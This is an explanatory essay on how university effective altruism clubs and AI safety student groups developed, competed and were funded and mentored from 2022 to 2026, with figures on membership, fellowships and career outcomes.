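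Gledhill, however, thought some decisions would improve if EAs were a large minority of the people working on the most pressing problems instead of an overwhelming majority. FTX had started a discussion about whether EAs trusted each other too much. EAs in the minority might also take outsiders' ideas more seriously. AI safety clubs that bring in people with no attachment to EA could therefore improve reasoning across the field, even if discussion at their meetings is less careful than at a good EA club.

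### Whether members need to be altruists

That depends on whether people without EA's moral outlook will do the work. Claire Zabel (2023), who had led Open Philanthropy's team for growing the longtermist part of EA, thought many would. In *EA and Longtermism*, she wanted recruiters who prioritize existential risk to talk more about the risks and less about EA and longtermism, because she worried that those labels were putting off people who could contribute a lot. The strongest counterargument she knew was that relatively few people working full time on risks from AI or biological threats had started because of existential risk alone. This seemed less true in 2023 than in July 2022, when she first wrote the memo.

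Jeyapragasan raised a more theoretical doubt, that people who join out of fear for themselves might notice how little their careers improve their own odds of survival and leave. Suppose one person's career lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by one in a million. That is worth 8,000 lives in expectation to someone who counts all eight billion people equally, but it is a tiny benefit, and a poor reason to choose a job, for someone who cares only about their own survival.

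People also take jobs for the pay, the colleagues and the intellectual interest, so the argument is less damaging than it looks. But capabilities research offers all of these too. Altruism may therefore matter more for keeping students in safety work when they are offered better-paid jobs than for getting them into an AI safety club. Jeyapragasan allowed that strong ethical commitments might matter more for lasting career changes than he had estimated.

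### Value drift

A club's founding aims can also fade as its leaders graduate, which organizers call value drift. The Madison organizers considered this the most serious long-term risk of their specialist clubs. For instance, they could imagine the biosecurity club becoming an ordinary professional society with no particular interest in catastrophes. They planned to require that the clubs' leaders be committed to EA and attend the EA club's leadership meetings, and they had one EA team handle publicity for all the clubs. They admitted they could do little if a leader took a club in another direction. No EA-driven leader had yet left, so the safeguards were untested.

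A drawback of these safeguards is that many members of the specialist clubs barely knew what EA was or that their club was connected to it. The Madison organizers had worried that members would feel deceived when they found out, but nobody they asked seemed bothered. An EA club can also drift from its original purpose. If Banerjee was right about Columbia, the club there was founded to ask which problem matters most but came to mainly produce people worried about AI.

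### Later views

Jeyapragasan moved somewhat closer to McCurdy's position later in 2023. On a panel with her at EA Global in Boston, one of the movement's conferences, he said he had been surprised by how many of the most involved members of his AI safety group had later joined EA or were already part of it. He now thought EA communities encouraged people to take ideas seriously and act on them in a way that was fairly rare. He also suggested that as governments took on AI risk, EAs might do more good by working on questions that few others would, such as whether digital minds can suffer.

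He gave no numbers, and he grouped members who were EAs first with those who joined EA afterwards. The first group is evidence that the AI safety club depended on EA recruitment, while the second suggests that an AI safety club can itself bring people into EA. Without knowing how many members were in each, an organizer can't tell whether founding an AI safety club first would eventually give a university both kinds of group.

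MacAskill's fear that AI would crowd out everything else persists. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes an EA retreat where, apart from a short talk on donating, almost all the sessions were about technical AI safety or AI policy, with a little biosecurity. The writer, used to retreats from before 2023, expected hard questions about which charities work best but found people unsure whether any charities work.

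In 2026 Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued for reviving EA in the post *Effective altruism will be great again*. He thought it was worth building a professional AI safety field open to people with any moral views. But he said that after FTX collapsed, nearly everyone moved into that field and too few kept working on EA itself. He wrote that the most impressive people he knew had started by wanting to do good, worked through the arguments for themselves, and come to trust the methods more than any particular conclusion.

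One commenter doubted that such a community could last if its members also treated AI safety as settled. The commenter wrote that "EA is no longer agnostic" about how to do the most good, so people in other fields gain less from its conferences than they used to. The commenter also claimed that funding for other causes had dried up, but partly withdrew this after someone pointed out that Coefficient Giving had raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell from $100 million to $275 million. GiveWell recommends global health charities. More funding for other causes doesn't make EA events more useful to the people who work on them, though.

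Another commenter said it is hard to design a programme that suits the whole potential audience, because about half think AI is obviously the biggest thing happening and the other half think it is obviously overhyped. Reardon replied that EA should be where people form such views. He was starting a project to support local EA groups on that basis. He wanted to judge the groups by whether their members pushed back well on his own opinions, rather than by how many took jobs at approved organizations, though he would also consider the project a failure if very few went on to do ambitious, useful work.

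## What happened to both kinds of group after 2023

AI safety groups multiplied after 2023. EA groups shrank for about two years and then began to recover. It is hard to say how much of that decline the AI safety groups caused.

### Counting the AI safety groups

The published counts cover different things, so they are easy to misread. Chen counted 16 groups in mid-2022 and about 30 that November, but both counts included EA clubs, which made up most of the 16. Chin and Rodskog found AI safety groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities (*Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, 2026).

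Comparing only American universities is fairer. Chen listed 11 of them, but only MIT's entry named an AI safety club. Harvard's club was announced the same day, so the number of American universities with a dedicated group probably rose from about two to at least 37 in four years. By Chen's looser definition, the number rose from 11 to at least 37, and probably more, since some EA clubs presumably still run an AI safety course at universities with no separate group.

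Worldwide figures are rougher. Organizers who pooled their experience in 2024 put the total at about 70. Kairos, the nonprofit that now provides most of these groups' support, described a network of about 50 when it was looking for its third employee. The two figures probably differ because of who was counting, since Kairos may have included only the groups it was in touch with. Kairos' *Head of Groups*, a job advertisement from 2026, gives "nearly 100".

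Some groups have probably shut down. An organizer of a new AI safety group at the University of Southern California took part in the 2023 debate, but Chin and Rodskog list that university as having no group in 2026. They compiled their list by hand, so they may have missed the group. But the organizers who compared notes in 2024 said finding successors was a significant challenge, as it is for EA clubs.

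### A separate organization for AI safety groups

CEA was at first the main source of mentoring for both kinds of group. Its Organizer Support Program pairs student organizers with experienced mentors before a semester starts. In 2023, the program began accepting AI safety organizers too, in response to demand. CEA then hired Agustín Covarrubias to build separate support for them.

*Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) gave two main reasons. AI safety groups needed help that CEA wasn't set up to give, such as technical training and different ways of talking to the public. CEA's programme also had a public identity "heavily focused on EA groups", which would be a handicap if many future organizers came from outside EA. When CEA advertised for a second co-founder in April 2024, it added that AI safety groups had mostly copied EA groups' methods, and that not all of them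 had transferred well.

In October 2024, CEA also gave its own reason for the spin-off, describing it as part of an effort to stay focused on "principles-first" (cause-neutral) EA groups. The spin-off was a small, practical version of the separation MacAskill had wanted.

When the new organization, Kairos, launched, it took over the mentoring programme for AI safety organizers and SPAR, a part-time research programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its own funding programme for university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. Open Philanthropy had already passed its EA groups to CEA.

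Kairos combined the money and the mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship. According to Kairos, each group gets $500 to start and then a budget that the organizers draft with their mentor. Organizers also get regular calls with their mentor, workshops and a library of guides. Pathfinder accepts only groups focused on AI safety or AI policy and refers EA groups to CEA. Organizers who run an AI safety course inside an EA club, as Georgia Tech's did in 2022, are in the middle of McCurdy's continuum and therefore no longer have an obvious place to apply.

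In late 2023, CEA suspended guaranteed stipends for organizers of new EA groups because it thought the money could do more good elsewhere. Pathfinder offers stipends only to some graduate students. So the undergraduate pay that embarrassed Banerjee at Columbia has become much less common in both kinds of group, although neither organization cited his concerns as a reason for the change.

The programme has grown quickly since then. Kairos reported in 2026 that it had gone from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. Starting from 15 overstates the growth a little, because CEA had reported 35 people from 31 groups in the first round that the programme ran independently. Measured from that round, the number of organizers has roughly tripled in two years. In autumn 2025, there were 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos' *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*.

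Money is no longer scarce. Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years, and Kairos has set aside $9.5 million of that for university groups. Spread evenly over 100 groups, that would be about $47,500 per group per year. Kairos also plans to hire regional organizers who each look after several groups, and to let organizers spend time with groups at other universities.

AI safety groups are still short of founders. Chin and Rodskog, who each founded such a group, started the AI Safety Seeding Initiative in July 2026 with funding from Kairos to look for more. They argue that a new group usually depends on an unusual student who has heard of AI safety despite having no group on campus to teach it, knows that support exists, and is willing to become "the AI safety person" on campus. They plan to search social media and online communities for likely students, talk to each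 for 20 minutes, and then help the good ones find co-founders, build a website and apply to Pathfinder. They may also lend organizers to especially promising groups to do some of the work.

This could well produce more groups, but it is less clear that they will be good, since a student who needed persuading may give up sooner than one who started unprompted. Chin and Rodskog also justify the effort by citing a 2023 survey in which university groups were the most common influence on careers in catastrophic risk. Few AI safety groups were more than a year old then, so most of that influence must have come from EA clubs.

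### The Harvard and MIT groups today

HAIST is now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), and it teaches policy as well as technical research. In summer 2025 it offered a seven-week policy course and an eight-week technical course to students and recent graduates around Boston, and to professionals spending the summer there. Topics in the technical course included interpretability and learning from human feedback, while the policy course covered audits of AI systems and semiconductor regulation. In-person participants still did the reading during the meeting, as HAIST's first members had.

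The two clubs now divide the work. MIT AI Alignment sends students interested in policy to the Harvard course and runs the technical introduction itself. Each section of the introduction has about ten people and two facilitators, with dinner provided. The clubs also hold a joint weekend retreat each semester for students, professors and people working in the field.

Full membership of MAIA is harder to get than a place on its course. Applicants must have finished the course or have equivalent experience, and must complete an application that takes about an hour and includes a technical part. The executive board then decides case by case. Members must live near Boston, but they don't have to be students at MIT or anywhere else. They get a 24-hour office, computing resources, weekly research discussions and small meetings with visiting researchers. MAIA also helps run an intensive machine learning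 course outside term, which aims to teach people enough to replicate published papers. This fills a gap that the Harvard and MIT organizers had noticed in their 2022 programme.

### Where members went

MAIA names OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research, the evaluation organization METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the employers of its members and alumni. It gives no numbers. A job at OpenAI or Anthropic may be in capabilities research rather than safety.

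The people behind the Seeding Initiative are another set of cases. Chin founded VAISI, the AI safety group at the University of Virginia, which now runs introductory courses in safety and policy. In 2022, the university had appeared on Chen's list only through its EA club. Rodskog founded the group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. One of their advisers, Jeremy Kintana, directed the AI safety group at Wisconsin–Madison and now works for Kairos. Another, Tzu Kit Chan, has started or mentored more than 50 groups and is chief of staff at Atlas Computing. These cases fit the suggestion that organizers may be a club's most useful recruits, but people who run a project to start clubs are bound to include some who benefited from clubs themselves.

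In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues report that more than 15 members found AI safety roles in that academic year, which they call an outlier. That is a lot for one student club, though "roles" may include fellowships and internships as well as permanent jobs. Khire and colleagues advise other groups to look deliberately for talent during the introductory course and then invest heavily in the people they find.

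The broadest figure comes from Kairos, which identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programmes. Staff had an AI agent search for past participants, then checked each case by hand. Kairos has trained more than 1,200 people, so the share is up to about 7%, well above the 1% that Stiffman predicted in 2022 for members of AI safety communities. But most of those 1,200 people were not ordinary club members. They include SPAR researchers and Pathfinder organizers, who were already committed enough to apply, and some would have found jobs anyway. Others joined too recently to have had time to find one. Kairos thinks it was responsible for a large fraction of the 80, partly because many had no contact with any other AI safety programme.

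### How the advice changed

In summer 2024 organizers from 13 AI safety groups compared what they had learned, and about 15 organizers voted on a list of claims at a workshop. They still favored two early practices, voting nine to two for doing the reading during meetings and by the same margin for accepting fewer than half the applicants to an introductory course. They found graduate students hard to attract unless the group offered them a chance to lead or mentor. Jeyapragasan's experience suggests that EA groups may find it even harder.

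In 2022, Chen advised leaving existential risk out of publicity. Nearly everyone at the later workshop thought clubs should mention catastrophic risks openly, although a majority still opposed being as truthful as possible if that meant sounding "doomy". By then the subject was in the news, so clubs had less to gain from hiding it.

They were also wary of EA. Nine organizers voted against holding joint socials or coworking sessions with the university's EA club, and three or four were in favour. Some worried that the link to EA would put off students curious about AI safety and hurt the safety group's reputation. Others valued the motivation that EA members brought, especially where the two clubs shared organizers. One compromise was to hold joint events only occasionally.

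Early in 2025 people began to make a different argument, based on how soon powerful AI might arrive. Human safety researchers would be largely obsolete once AI systems could do nearly all the work that people now do remotely. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of AI reaching that point by the end of 2027. A first-year student who needed five years of training would then be too late to contribute, so a club should concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. Technically skilled students who couldn't contribute that fast might go into AI governance, where they would have less to learn before reaching the frontier.

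One reader objected that people with little experience had often produced some of the best safety research, and that undergraduates would often be the better choice over a two-year horizon. Kairos later reached a similar view. It had considered moving away from early-career people because it thought even the best of them took one to three years to have an impact. In 2026 it lowered its estimate to five to nine months and decided to expand its work with university groups.

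The new estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, roughly the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% in Pathfinder. If staff judge promise partly by how quickly someone moves into the field, the estimate will be too low. Some students also start quickly because they drop out of university to work on AI safety, which will hurt them if it goes badly. Those who start a job after six months may not yet be useful in it. Still, if the best undergraduates can start that quickly, the case for concentrating on graduate students is weaker.

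But Kairos also noticed that SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and that many applicants said recent AI news had prompted them. If students are already worried about AI when they arrive, a club adds less by introducing them to the problem. It may need to spend more of its time on a few people who want to work on it, as Georgia Tech recommends.

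### EA groups after FTX

The clearest figures on the decline of EA groups come from the Netherlands. In a reply to *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* (Leong, 2024), James Herbert reported that about 291 people completed an introductory EA fellowship at a Dutch university group in 2022 and about 212 did in 2023, a fall of 27%. The count excluded AI safety courses. Organizers told him there was "far less interest in EA programmes" and a lot of interest in AI safety ones.

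The Dutch figures can't separate the effect of FTX's collapse from that of ChatGPT's release. Leong added a third possible cause, at least for Sydney, which was that fewer students were coming to campus after the pandemic.

The number of groups across CEA's network looked steadier. CEA's support programme accepted 98 organizers from 63 groups in spring 2024 and 97 organizers from 66 groups that autumn. The spring figures may include some AI safety groups, since CEA was still separating them from the EA groups. In autumn 2024, about twice as many EA groups as AI safety groups were getting this kind of mentoring. These numbers don't measure how many students came to meetings or how many EA clubs had closed without asking for help.

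An organizer of the University of Chicago's EA club later wrote, based on conversations with other organizers, that many EA groups had shut down or become small, and that much of this was because organizers had left for AI safety groups. EA clubs at several universities, including Stanford, Michigan and Brown, seemed to need someone to take them over. This is the crowding out that McCurdy had warned about, but EA clubs were fragile long before AI safety groups competed with them. Stanford's club had Zabel and Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood Research, as members in 2015, but it collapsed the following year and had one active member for several years.

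CEA's own priorities contributed to the slump. In *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, Robinson and Howie (2025) acknowledged that CEA had deliberately given growth a low priority during 2024 while it rebuilt its staff and cut costs. They committed CEA to a principles-first approach and ruled out turning it into an AI organization. They also promised what CEA called the first concerted effort to grow EA since FTX.

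CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that the number of people engaging with its programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%, after moderate decreases in 2023 and 2024. Most of these people had little to do with university groups. CEA's widest category grew from 47,000 to 58,000 people, including over 40,000 who had looked at three or more pages of its introductory website. The number who logged in to the EA Forum rose by only 1%.

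In the same results, introductory events at the groups in CEA's main support programme drew about 1,500 people in 2025, up from about 1,000 the year before. This 50% rise is the best available sign that EA groups are recovering. But CEA may have been supporting more groups, and going to one introductory event takes much less commitment than finishing a fellowship. The Dutch groups would have needed 37% more completions than in 2023 to return to their 2022 level. EA Netherlands, the national organization, aimed for 100 completions of its own introductory programme in 2025 and regarded even 60–70% of that as a strong result. It may have been counting a different programme, so these figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 212.

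### McCurdy's picture of the future

In 2023, McCurdy hoped that five to fifteen leading universities would each have a strong AI safety group and a strong cause-neutral effective altruism group. The number of AI safety groups is now well above what she described, but their ties to professors are weaker than she wanted. In 2024, after two years of fast growth, organizers were very confident that most large AI safety groups were doing too little to reach faculty.

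EA groups have depended more on CEA, where McCurdy was by then running the groups team. In summer 2024 her colleagues chose ten universities, eight American and two British, for extra help, including earlier mentoring and a retreat for organizers. They also began looking for someone to lead the strategy for these universities. Ten is in the middle of McCurdy's range. The choice suggests that CEA didn't expect strong EA groups to survive at the top universities without extra help.

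The two kinds of group now have different funders and mentors, and many AI safety organizers would rather not hold even social events with the EA group. A student who finishes an AI safety course and starts to wonder whether pandemics matter more may have an EA group on her campus, but whether anyone tells her about it increasingly depends on individual organizers.
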